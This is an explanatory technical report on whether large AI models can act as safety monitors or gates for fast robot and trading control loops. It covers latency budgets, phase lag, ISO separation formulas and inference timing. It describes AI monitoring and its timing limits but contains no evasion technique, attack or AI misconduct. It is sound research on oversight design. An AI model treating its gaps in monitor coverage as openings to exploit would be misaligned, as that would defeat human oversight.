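# Latency budgets and the limits of large-model oversight in fast control loops

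## Control loops, large models and monitors

A control loop is a repeated cycle in which a machine measures something, computes a response and acts on it. A thermostat runs one slow loop, while a robot arm runs several fast ones at once. Automated trading systems work similarly, with prices in place of sensor readings and orders in place of movements. Large-model oversight means having a large AI model, of the kind behind modern chatbots, judge what such a system does or is about to do, with some power to stop it. These models can recognise dangers for which nobody wrote a rule, but each judgement takes from a tenth of a second to many seconds, and a fast loop can act thousands of times in that time.

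Engineers describe a loop by its rate, the number of cycles per second in hertz (Hz), or by its period, the time one cycle takes. At 1,000 Hz, or 1 kHz, the period is one millisecond. Real cycles start a little early or a little late, and engineers call this variation jitter. It matters because a correction that arrives late answers a state the machine has already left. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act on the physical world, gives this timing condition for a single cycle:

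C + B + J < D ≤ T

Here C is the longest time the computation can take, including reading sensors and writing commands, B is the longest delay from other work on the same computer, J is the largest jitter, D is the deadline and T is the period. Every term on the left is a worst case, because a low average does not prevent missed deadlines. A 1 kHz loop that usually finishes in half a millisecond but sometimes needs three will sometimes miss its deadline.

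### One robot arm, layer by layer

When a robot arm picks a cup off a table, the lowest level of control runs its electric motors. A motor's torque depends on its current, so the innermost loop measures the current and adjusts the voltage. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that throws and catches baseballs. Its current loop runs at 16 kHz, inside position and velocity loops at 4 kHz. The motor drives of *Tripody* (2026), a construction robot, have similar rates, 15 kHz for current and 5 kHz for velocity. Control at this level works with quantities such as current and voltage, and nothing in it represents the cup.

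The Franka arm, a common research robot, accepts commands and returns joint measurements at 1 kHz, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. The programmer writes a function, and the robot's software calls it every cycle with the arm's current state and the length of the last cycle, which Franka Robotics gives as one millisecond "unless packet losses occur". This function can be very short. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how controller settings affect robot learning, it multiplies the gap between the desired and measured joint positions by a stiffness, subtracts a damping term proportional to velocity, and adds a correction torque. Each joint behaves as if a spring and a shock absorber tied it to its target. The same code also caps the torque and limits how quickly it may change, a safety check that takes a few arithmetic operations per joint each cycle.

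In *Tune to Learn*, a learned policy, meaning a program that turns observations into actions, supplies the target positions at 50 Hz. In many newer robots, a large policy computes a batch of actions and a simple program plays them back one at a time. For the humanoid in *WB-WAM* (2026), a large model predicts 32 actions, and the robot plays the first 20 at 20 Hz. A separate tracking policy follows them at 50 Hz, and motor commands go out at 500 Hz. The large model processes the scene again after one second of playback.

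Some robots add another layer that decides what to attempt. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) gives rates for several. In Helix, a vision-language model passes its conclusions at 7 to 9 Hz to a policy running at 200 Hz. Hi Robot sends subtasks in words about once a second, or whenever a user interrupts. HAMSTER draws a single path across the camera image, then leaves execution to a lower layer for the whole attempt.

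| Layer | What passes through it | Typical rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | amperes and volts | 15,000–16,000 Hz | about 0.06 ms |
| Joint control | joint angles, velocities, torques | 500–5,000 Hz | 0.2–2 ms |
| Playback of planned actions | the next target position | 20–200 Hz | 5–50 ms |
| Policy inference | camera images, an instruction | 1–50 Hz | 20 ms–1 s |
| Task planning | goals and subtasks, often in words | once a second to once a task | 1 s to minutes |

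The upper layers can run slowly, but only up to a point. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) tests this on a policy that controls force while a robot plugs in an industrial connector. With fresh decisions at 50 Hz, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. When the policy made decisions less often and the robot carried out the steps in between without new observations, success fell to 36% at 30 Hz, 20% at both 15 Hz and 5 Hz, and 12% at 1 Hz. The slower conditions had only 25 attempts each, so the difference between 20% and 12% is just two successes, but the drop from 80% to 36% is much harder to attribute to chance. If this policy were slowed to one observation per second so that a reviewer could keep up, it would mostly fail at its task.

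### Vision-language-action models

Large models have entered this stack through policies called vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a VLA as a model that has learned from images and text on the web and is then trained further to output robot actions. The term dates from RT-2 in 2023, which wrote actions as if they were words. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide a VLA into a visual encoder that turns camera images into lists of numbers, a language backbone that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the commands.

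Most VLAs learn by imitation. People operate a robot, a computer records what the cameras saw and what the operator did, and training then minimises

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l)

where π is the probability the policy gives to the operator's action aₜ, given the observations so far and the instruction l. In words, the policy learns to do what the operator probably would have done.

Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, and the large ones produce only a few answers a second. A robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. The usual solution is the action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from one computation. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reports in *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) that its models output 50 actions at a time, enough for one second. Kadam and Parsa note that chunking also reduces drift. A policy that decides afresh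 at every step can drift because each small error produces a slightly unfamiliar scene, which makes the next decision slightly worse.

While a robot plays out a chunk of actions, it does not react to what it sees. *TIDAL* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "execution blind spot". Because what the robot is trying to do changes slowly while the positions of things change fast, the method computes the meaning of the scene once, reuses it for a while, and refreshes only the movement, at about 9 Hz compared with 2.4 Hz for the ordinary method. Performance at catching moving objects doubled, but it fell slightly on tasks where nothing moved. If a policy can reuse its understanding of a scene for a second or so, a verdict from a slow monitor on that understanding may stay valid for as long, but a verdict on the gripper's exact position will not.

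How the layers connect also determines what an outsider can inspect. In the designs Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, the upper model passes down something readable, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on an image. In dual-system designs, the slow half passes numbers to the fast half, and a reviewer would need extra tools to recognize an instruction such as "pick up the knife" in them.

### What a monitor adds

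A monitor is a component that evaluates what another component does or is about to do, and can raise an alarm or stop it. It can be a single comparison against a limit or a model as large as the policy.

A capable policy trained by imitation may still need a monitor, because the formula above has a term for matching the operator but none for harm. The policy can learn some caution from careful operators, but only for situations that came up in the recordings, and it outputs actions without judging whether acting is acceptable. *Physical AI* therefore separates proposing an action from permitting it. The policy may propose to go on grasping, but a local safety layer must be able to refuse if a joint is close to its limit or the force is too high. The monograph describes three paths through a robot's software: a task loop that chooses what to do, a local control loop that regulates motion,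 and a protection path that can cut or limit the motors by itself. It also points out that two programs on one computer are not independent, since a power failure stops both.

Refusing an action because of its force is easy to automate, but wider judgement is harder. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot able to do many tasks may need guardrails that are "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's own. That breadth has so far come from large models, and Li and colleagues warn that the delay can make a correct intervention useless in a situation that unfolds in milliseconds.

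The layer the monitor watches also matters. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips when it does so. A monitor that checked the plan would have approved it.

### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, such as those where the robot is too close, moving too fast or pressing too hard. Once an engineer has specified that set, checking for it takes measurement and arithmetic, and decades of control theory offer ways to prove that a machine will stay outside it. Industrial standards supply some of the limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), for instance, cites ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on power and force for robots that work beside people.

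Semantic safety concerns what things are and what they are for. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater. The blanket's position is dangerous because the object underneath produces heat, which the coordinates alone don't show, and no list of such facts is ever complete. For a long time there was no way to put such rules into a machine. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes a roboticist's complaint from 2009 about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large models made it possible to use rules written in English directly.

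Designers therefore usually divide the work between layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its robot models, puts reasoning about semantic safety at the top and physical safety systems, such as collision avoidance, at the bottom.

Answering a single semantic safety question often doesn't require a large model. A temperature sensor can detect a hot pan, and a small image classifier can distinguish a child from an adult fairly well. A large model is useful because there are many possible questions and nobody knows in advance which one will come up in the next kitchen. Small monitors are therefore still an option wherever a job is narrow.

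The two kinds of safety also overlap. Whether the person in front of the robot is a child is a semantic fact, and it should affect how hard the arm may push. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum by how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to follow. They argue that semantic violations tend to have the longer delay, which gives a slow judge its best chance of intervening in time. For example, noticing the blanket on the heater requires a large model, but the blanket also takes time to catch fire. The correlation is loose, though. In one benchmark scene in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a child already has a grandmother's pill in his mouth, so the robot has only seconds to act on a hazard that takes understanding to recognise.

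### The path of an electronic order

An electronic order passes through a comparable chain. Trading systems mostly react to events rather than to a clock, so their loop has no fixed period. The exchange sends a message with a new price. The firm's program uses it to compute a signal, which is an estimate that something is worth buying or selling. The program then writes an order, such as one to buy 500 shares at no more than $20.10. The order goes through pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests of its size, its price and the firm's remaining credit. It then reaches the exchange, whose matching engine searches for a sell order at that price or lower. If there is one, the two orders trade and the firm receives a report of the fill. Otherwise, the order waits in the exchange's order book until a seller turns up or the firm cancels it. The fastest firms get from price message to outgoing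 order in microseconds or less.

Surveillance comes later, over minutes, days or months. Software and staff at the firm, the exchange and the regulator search the records for manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and intends to cancel them before they trade. A numerical limit can catch an order for a million shares instead of a thousand, but detecting spoofing requires inferring a purpose from a pattern of orders that each look normal. This difference roughly parallels the one between physical and semantic safety.

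Trading and robotics differ in how safely an action can be stopped. A robot can often stop an arm halfway through a movement. A trading firm can cancel a waiting order, but a filled order is a contract. Except in rare cases when an exchange annuls a plainly mistaken trade, the firm can get out only by trading in the opposite direction at whatever price the market then offers. Holding back an unsent order, however, usually means only a missed opportunity, while a robot that freezes with a pot of boiling water in its gripper remains a hazard.

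### Where a slow judge could have a veto

Suppose a large model needs one second to decide whether an action is acceptable. In that second, the current loop of the baseball-throwing robot runs 16,000 times and the joint loop of a Franka arm runs 1,000 times. A VLA plays about one chunk of actions, Hi Robot issues about one subtask, and a fast trading firm may send and cancel thousands of orders. A large model is too slow to veto actions at the bottom of the stack, and a current reading would give it nothing to judge anyway. A one-second delay matters little at the top, where a planner chooses the next task or a firm decides which strategy to switch on. The uncertain cases are in the middle, where a chunk is about to play or an order is about to be sent. These actions are meaningful enough to judge, but the time available is about as long as the model needs, or far shorter. It remains to be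 determined which of these layers a slow judge can actually veto, and what has to guard the rest.

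## The latency budget: when a verdict comes in time

A one-second verdict on a blanket lying on a heater comes early, while the same verdict on a knife moving towards a hand is probably useless. The difference is in how long the hazard takes to do damage. A verdict comes in time if

sensing + judging + reacting < time to harm

Sensing runs from the first observable sign of the hazard until the monitor has the data. Judging runs from then until the verdict, and reacting runs from the verdict until the machine reaches a safe state, which for a moving arm usually means standstill. The time to harm starts at the same first sign and ends when even an instant stop could no longer prevent the damage. Braking time therefore counts only on the left-hand side. The latency budget is the time available and its division among the three steps.

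A large model mostly adds to the judging time, but the other two steps aren't negligible. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, timed each step on a clothes-folding robot by filming its arm in front of a screen that displayed the time. The camera's timestamps ran 17.7 ms behind the scene, and the image took another 32.8 ms to reach the computer. The policy computed for 61.6 ms, and the arm began to follow a new command 15.3 ms after the computer sent it. These delays add up to about 127 ms, and the model accounts for slightly less than half. When Wu and colleagues cut the model's time to 22 ms, a 2.8-fold speedup, the total delay fell by only about 31%. On this robot, even a monitor that judged instantly would need 66 ms before the arm began to respond, plus the time to brake.

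Monitors also lose time between observations. If a monitor starts each judgement when the last one ends, it will miss a hazard that appears just after it captures its input, and can only detect it in the next judgement. A monitor that needs one second per judgement can therefore take nearly two seconds to report a new hazard.

### Loop period and time to harm

Comparing a model's latency with the period of the control loop makes sense when the model is the policy, but not when it is a monitor. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) treats the 33 ms period of a 30 Hz robot as a deadline that recurs every cycle, and a policy that misses it leaves the robot acting on old observations.

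A one-second judgement about the blanket on the heater is still in time, even though a 1 kHz joint loop runs through a thousand periods while it is being made. In a 50 Hz loop, a check that takes 10 ms, half a period, always meets the loop's deadline. But if a blade is 5 mm from a finger and moving towards it at 1 m/s, it reaches the finger in 5 ms, before the check has finished.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the control period alone is a poor guide to how much delay a task can tolerate. They kept a simulated robot's control rate at 20 Hz while varying its policy's delay and the target's speed. When the target moved at 1 mm/s, a 200 ms delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. At 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate for setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The rate for picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5%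 to 74%.

The loop period was 50 ms in all of these trials, so it can't explain the differences. Much of the variation comes from the precision each task needs. The bowl has to land within about 3 cm of the right spot, and a plate moving at 0.1 m/s covers 2 cm in 200 ms and the full 3 cm in 300 ms. The failures in these trials were failed placements, not injuries, but a moving hazard's time to harm is calculated the same way, by dividing distance by closing speed.

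### Can a large model gate a fast loop?

A gate is a monitor whose approval an action must wait for. The argument that a large model cannot gate a fast loop has three premises:

1. A gate must answer before the action takes effect.
2. A loop running at 500 Hz acts every 2 ms.
3. A large model needs far longer than 2 ms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is correct if "action" means a single motor command. The premise about the model's speed is hard to dispute, since the fastest VLA that Jung and colleagues measured took 117 ms, nearly sixty periods of such a loop. The other two premises are weaker than they seem.

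A gate must, by definition, answer before an action takes effect. But people use gates to prevent harm, and an action can take effect long before it harms anyone. An arm that has moved 10 cm towards the wrong drawer can move back, so a verdict that arrives after the movement may still prevent as much harm as a gate would have. Requiring the verdict before the action takes effect is fully justified only when the effect is irreversible, as with a misapplied surgical tool, which is Li and colleagues' example, or a trading order that fills at once.

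Whether a movement is reversible depends on the situation. Lowering a gripper by 5 mm is reversible in empty air but may not be when there is a finger underneath. Letting reversible movements go ahead without review therefore still requires a check that runs at the speed of the loop, although the check can be simpler. Limits on distance, speed and force can define a region where most movements can be undone. They work less well when the danger depends on what the robot is handling, as when it tips a jug that may hold water or drain cleaner.

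The premise about the loop's speed is based on commands, but a large model would judge decisions. The *WB-WAM* humanoid's 500 motor commands a second follow from a plan that its large model renews about once a second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a policy meant to supply a command every 20 ms, although the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 ms. It can do this because it produces actions in chunks. A monitor that judges whole chunks has perhaps a second for each one, compared with 2 ms for a monitor that judges individual motor commands.

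Still, the decision doesn't determine everything that happens afterwards. If an arm with a spring-like joint controller runs into something, it falls behind its target and pushes harder. The controller adds this force without a command from any model, so a reviewer's approval of the path doesn't cover it.

A chunk can also wait only so long for approval. *DynamicVLA* (2026) tests this with a policy for handling moving objects, which takes about six control steps to compute each chunk of 20 actions. Success held steady with up to about four steps of added delay. With longer delays, the robot ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, and success fell. A reviewer of that policy's output could therefore take about four steps, but not many more.

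So the argument shows that a large model cannot inspect every motor command or prevent harm that develops faster than it can answer, but it does not settle whether the model can approve the decisions behind the commands.

### Delay inside the loop

A gate can do damage even if it approves everything, because corrections that wait for approval arrive late. Control engineers express this as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which a response trails, measured in degrees:

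phase lag = 360° × frequency × delay

Suppose an arm sways five times a second, so one sway takes 200 ms. A correction that arrives 20 ms late trails by a tenth of a cycle, or 36°. One that arrives 100 ms late trails by half a cycle, or 180°. At that delay, a push meant to oppose the movement arrives when the arm is already swinging back, and makes the swing bigger.

A stable loop's phase margin is the amount of lag it can absorb before its oscillations stop dying away. Course notes on feedback control from MIT OpenCourseWare recommend designing the controller as if there were no delay, then checking how much margin the delay leaves. If there is too little, the designer can add phase lead by making the controller anticipate more, or make the loop respond more slowly. With a large model in the path, the second remedy sacrifices much of the loop's speed. A loop with a 45° margin at 5 Hz can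 tolerate a delay of 25 ms. For the same margin to cover a one-second delay, the loop could respond only to disturbances slower than 0.125 Hz, or one cycle every eight seconds. That might be fast enough to keep a slow vehicle on course, but it is too slow to hold a tool steady against a surface.

Slowing the loop doesn't work for some machines either. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) proved that when a system is unstable, meaning that it drifts away from balance if left alone, no linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate more than a certain delay. A standing humanoid is one such system. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear controllers or ones that change their settings as they run.

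Only delay in the path of the corrections has this effect. A monitor that runs alongside the loop and intervenes when it detects a problem adds no lag. A gate on whole plans doesn't slow the joint loops underneath either, but the robot may have to stand still while it waits. Whether that is safe depends on what the robot is doing, and pausing can also hurt performance. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, dropping a package into a moving basket, pauses of 200 ms slowed the arm's average approach by 34%. Letting the robot keep moving while the policy computed raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% at a basket speed of 0.1 m/s.

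### How machine-safety engineers set the budget

An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 55 cm during 0.55 s of judging. The 66 ms that the clothes-folding robot needs for everything else would add about 7 cm, and braking at 5 m/s² another 10 cm, for a total of roughly 72 cm. At 0.1 m/s, the arm travels 5.5 cm during judging and only a millimetre during braking, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

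Factory engineers do the same sum when they place a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when somebody reaches through. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third and current edition of the standard ISO 13855, governs how far from the hazard such a safeguard must stand. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

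S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the separation distance. K is a person's approach speed, which is 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. If the distance calculated for a hand exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate it with the lower speed, provided the result is still at least 500 mm. D (written D_DS in the standard) allows for how far a hand can reach past the safeguard before triggering it. Z allows for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. T is the overall response time, which is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

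Rearranging the formula gives the latency budget again:

T ≤ (S − D − Z) / K

The left side is the time for sensing, judging and reacting, and the right side is the time a person needs to cover the usable distance. A large model with a latency of 0.55 s adds 1,600 mm/s × 0.55 s = 880 mm to the separation, and a one-second model adds 1.6 m. A fenced warehouse cell may have that much room, but a workbench that a person shares with a robot usually doesn't.

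Meeting the required distance shows only that a large model's verdict comes in time. It doesn't make the model an acceptable safeguard under the ISO standard. The standard also excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers safeguards only for people aged 14 and over, whereas a home robot will encounter toddlers who run, jump and fall. The 2024 edition does add calculations for mobile machines, where the separation must include the distance the hazard itself travels.

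Car makers use a related quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that the 2018 edition of the ISO 26262 standard defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time. Current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard calls for dividing up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

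Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, calculate how quickly a self-driving car must recover from a steering failure. If automatic steering fails on a tight city expressway bend at 50 km/h, the wheels straighten and the car leaves its lane 0.74 s later. The car needs 0.5 s to settle once steering returns, so 240 ms remain for detecting the failure and restoring control. A faster car doesn't always have a smaller budget. On a much gentler bend at 100 km/h, the budget is 490 ms. The engineers met the target by running a second controller in step with the main one, which keeps detection and switchover to a total of 10 ms or less. A large model that needed half a second to diagnose the failure would miss the budget on either road.

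This interval fits AI oversight imperfectly because it starts with a fault. A VLA can choose a dangerous action while every component works as designed, in which case no fault marks the start of the interval.

### Why the slowest answers count

ISO defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum, and Pilz instructs users to take the highest of ten measurements of T. An average would hide rare slow responses. Suppose a judge takes 0.3 s for 99 of every 100 verdicts and 5 s for the other one. Its mean latency is 0.35 s, which is within a 0.5 s budget, but one verdict in a hundred comes 4.5 s too late.

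Ten measurements may be enough for a relay and a brake whose timing hardly varies, but a test of that size would catch this judge's slow answer only about one time in ten. An engineer needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a delay that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Wu and colleagues' figure for their policy comes from 620 calls and leaves out the first, when the software was still compiling. Leaving it out is reasonable for comparing typical speeds, but a safety budget would have to include it unless the robot made a practice call before it started moving.

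Forecasting delays has a similar weakness. Black and colleagues' controller predicts its next delay from a record of past ones, which helps it join sequences of movements smoothly. But such a record is little help in predicting a delay longer than any it contains.

Tests of a monitor should measure its latency on dangerous scenes separately, because it may be slower on them. A crowded or unfamiliar scene may lead a reasoning model to write more before it answers, and hazards are probably more common in such scenes. For some jobs, being late for one hazard in 1,000 would be acceptable, but a monitor that is late once in 1,000 times overall may be late for hazards more often than that.

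### Three hard cases

If a cup slips from a gripper whose fingers overlap it by 2 cm, and it falls freely, it is out of their grasp after √(2 × 0.02 / 9.8) s ≈ 64 ms. The clothes-folding robot's camera and motors need 66 ms between them, so it would drop the cup even if the verdict were instantaneous. If friction lets the fingers still carry nine-tenths of the weight, the slip takes about 200 ms. A touch sensor connected directly to the grip controller could use that time, but a large model fed by a camera generally could not. The model would also have little to judge by then, since the right response is almost always to grip harder. A large model is better suited to judging how much squeezing a paper cup of hot coffee can take, which it can do before the robot picks up the cup.

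In the second case, a robot's blade moves at 1 m/s towards a hand 30 cm away, and the hand moves towards the blade at the standard's 2 m/s. They meet in 100 ms. Sensing and starting to respond take 66 ms, which leaves 34 ms. Braking from 1 m/s at 10 m/s² takes 100 ms, so no judge of any size could stop the blade in time. However, if the person came in through a door 4 m away at walking speed, they took about 2.5 s to reach the robot. A monitor that recognises a moving knife and an approaching person as a dangerous combination can raise the alarm when the person is still at the door. The time to harm thus depends partly on which signs a monitor can recognise, and a large model's broader understanding can make up for some of its slowness. Raising the alarm this early also causes more false alarms, because most people who walk into a kitchen never put a hand near the knife.

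The third case is a series of movements that are harmless individually but harmful together. A cleaning robot pours bleach into a bucket, and ten minutes later it adds an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas. Both pours are ordinary cleaning and stay within every limit on speed and force. A large model that receives only the current action may approve each pour well within its latency budget. A faster model would not help, because the monitor needs a record of the first pour or access to the whole plan. Even a record can be wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a single perception error can carry through a long sequence, so a monitor that mistook the bleach for water would find nothing wrong with the descaler. The information available to the monitor also determines how much time it has. If it has the plan, it has ten minutes. If it has only an accurate record of the first pour,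 it has the few seconds in which the robot reaches for the second bottle. Without either, it could not detect the danger until the gas had formed.

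## How fast a large model can answer

In the kitchen examples, a monitor has about 2.5 s while a person walks from the door to the knife, and a few seconds while the robot reaches for the second bottle. Whether a large model can answer in that time depends mostly on how much text it writes before its verdict, and partly on its size and hardware.

### Reading the weights

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes them one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. *LazyWeights* (2026) counts only two arithmetic operations per weight, far fewer than a graphics processor could do while it waits for the data. Memory therefore sets the pace, and the time per token cannot be shorter than

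t = P × b / B

where P is the number of weights (also called parameters), b is the number of bytes each one occupies and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.

A model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each occupies 14 GB, which it typically has to read from memory for every token it generates. At 1 TB/s, roughly the bandwidth of the RTX 4090 graphics card that many robotics researchers use, each read takes 14 ms, so a verdict of 100 tokens takes 1.4 s. In the 2 ms period of a 500 Hz loop, the same memory delivers 2 GB, enough to read a model of 1 billion parameters once, with no time left for anything else. Some models use only part of their weights for each token and need to read only that part.

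Real systems are slower than this. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculates that a model of 1.5 billion parameters needs at least 3.2 ms per token on an older card, and the best speed it measured was 63% of the speed that minimum would allow. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user, as they would serve a single robot. On the L4, a modest card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, one of these models needed 62 ms per token, close to the minimum. The H100, a data-centre chip, has eleven times the bandwidth but still needed about 15 ms, against a minimum of about 4 ms.

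Chen attributes the gap to the main processor, which has to separately launch the many small computations needed for each token. Recording the whole sequence of computations once and replaying it cut the H100's time to 11.8 ms per token. But that closes less than a third of the gap, so most of it must have other causes. At that speed, 100 tokens would still take 1.2 s.

### A score or an explanation

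A monitor can process the camera images and the instruction in a single pass through its weights and output a number, such as a probability of failure, without writing any text. Computation, rather than memory, usually limits the speed of that pass, because the processor applies each weight to every input token and images become a lot of tokens.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, assume three cameras with 256 tokens per image and a 32-token instruction, for a total of 800 tokens. A language model with 2 billion parameters needs 2 × 2 billion × 800 = 3.2 trillion operations to process them. The RTX 4090 can do at best 165 trillion operations a second, so the pass takes about 19 ms, compared with 4 ms for reading the weights. By the same calculation, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 68 ms to process one set of images. A 1-billion-parameter model,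 whose weights can just be read within a 2 ms period, would need almost 10 ms, so the memory calculation underestimates the time a camera-based monitor needs.

A model answers much more slowly when it writes its output one token at a time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a robot policy running on a B100 data-centre chip would take 3.2 ms to produce 50 actions if it computed them together and refined them in ten passes. A variant that writes each number of each action as a separate token would need 700 steps and take 328 ms.

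Measurements on an actual monitor show a similar pattern. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to catch a robot's mistakes. It checks the plan before the robot starts and compares images from before and after each subtask. On one H100, it took 0.68 s to give a verdict directly and 4.3 s when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning in its training examples averaged only 118 tokens, about a paragraph.

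| Version of Guardian | Accuracy on subtasks | Accuracy on plans | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning, answers directly | 80% | 78% | 0.68 s |
| Trained with reasoning, answers directly | 81% | 83% | 0.68 s |
| Trained with reasoning, writes it out | 83% | 84% | 4.3 s |

A model trained with written reasoning keeps most of the benefit for plans even if it then answers without writing any reasoning, but more of the benefit for subtasks depends on writing the reasoning out.

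Pacaud and colleagues also ran 120 trials on a real robot arm, and in half of them a person moved or swapped objects during the task. The robot succeeded in 43 trials without a monitor, 74 with a version of Guardian trained without reasoning, and 82 with the version that wrote out its reasoning. The difference between 74 and 82 could be chance. It may also reflect better repairs and not only better detection, since the robot's planner received the written reasoning as a hint for its next attempt. A verdict that took seconds was fast enough for these tasks because the robot was stacking cups and sorting fruit, and correcting its mistakes could wait until the end of a subtask.

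*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter monitor that outputs only scores, which estimate the task's current stage, the probability that something has failed and whether the job is finished. Each judgement covers eight moments from two or three cameras and takes 180 to 200 ms on a single workstation graphics card. In 40 trials of a real robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures.

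At that speed, a failure that appears just after the monitor captures its images can take almost 400 ms to show up in a verdict. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers almost 40 cm in that time. The delay would be short enough for the person at the kitchen door, but far too long for the blade that reaches a hand in 100 ms. The monitor would have missed the three undetected failures at any speed.

Much smaller monitors are faster but can still exceed the 2 ms period of a 500 Hz loop. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 9.7 ms for a visual failure detector, or nearly five periods.

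### On the robot, nearby or in the cloud

Engineers have worked harder on making robot policies fast than on making monitors fast. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is built around the same kind of vision-language model as a monitor, so its timings suggest how fast a monitor of similar size could be. Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated VLA timings for many combinations of model, chip and network. For each operation, they took either the time for the arithmetic or the time for moving the data, whichever was longer, and then added up the results. These estimates are best cases, and a carefully optimised program on an RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed.

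The table gives their predictions for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence with about 3 billion parameters. The two columns before these predictions show the memory formula's results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the same chips.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | 7B model, one token | 7B model, 100 tokens | π0, one action chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor (on the robot) | 270 GB/s | 52 ms | 5.2 s | 52.6 ms |
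| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 1,008 GB/s | 14 ms | 1.4 s | 31.1 ms |
| A100 (data centre) | 2,039 GB/s | 6.9 ms | 0.69 s | 16.2 ms |
| H100 (data centre) | 3,350 GB/s | 4.2 ms | 0.42 s | 6.2 ms |
| B100 (data centre) | 8,000 GB/s | 1.8 ms | 0.18 s | 3.2 ms |

The chip that fits on the robot is the slowest, so sending the images to another computer is often faster. Jiang and colleagues predict that π0 would take 8.4 ms on a nearby B100 over WiFi 7, including network time, and 73 ms over 4G. Even a consumer graphics card reached over WiFi is faster than the onboard chip. With 4G and a distant cloud server, however, the total rises to 273 ms. Splitting the model between robot and server usually adds delay, because the intermediate results are large and slow to send.

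The distant server can still return 50 answers a second if the robot keeps sending images without waiting for replies, but each answer arrives 273 ms after the images it describes. A monitor's specifications should therefore state its latency as well as its rate.

Models also take longer to answer when they are larger or have to process past events. An 81-billion-parameter version of π0 would take about 104 ms per decision on a B100. If the ordinary version also had to process its camera views from the last 1,000 steps, its time per decision would rise from 3.2 to 85 ms on the B100 and from 31 to 901 ms on the RTX 4090. A monitor that looks for the bleach in old camera images would be slowed similarly. A short written note that the bucket contains bleach would add only a few tokens, but it would help only if it was correct.

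### What ran at 480 Hz

In *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seriously challenge the premise that large models are slow. They cut π0's time per chunk on one RTX 4090 from 106.5 to 27.3 ms, with two camera views and without shrinking the model. Recording the model's thousand or more small computations and replaying them as a block removed about half of the original time. Merging redundant steps and tuning the large multiplications accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

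With two camera views, the policy takes 27.3 ms, fast enough to process every image from a camera that takes 30 a second. Adding a third view raises the time to 36.8 ms, so the policy has to skip some images. Ma and colleagues estimate that no program could run the two-view version in less than about 20.6 ms on that card, so it can't get much faster there without changes to the model or its number format.

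Ma and colleagues tested the policy by dropping a pen about 30 cm into a gripper that had to close at the right moment. The gripper caught it all ten times, with a total reaction time under 200 ms. They acknowledge that a far simpler network would have managed the same task. The test shows that a model with billions of parameters can react about as fast as a person, but the task required hardly any judgement.

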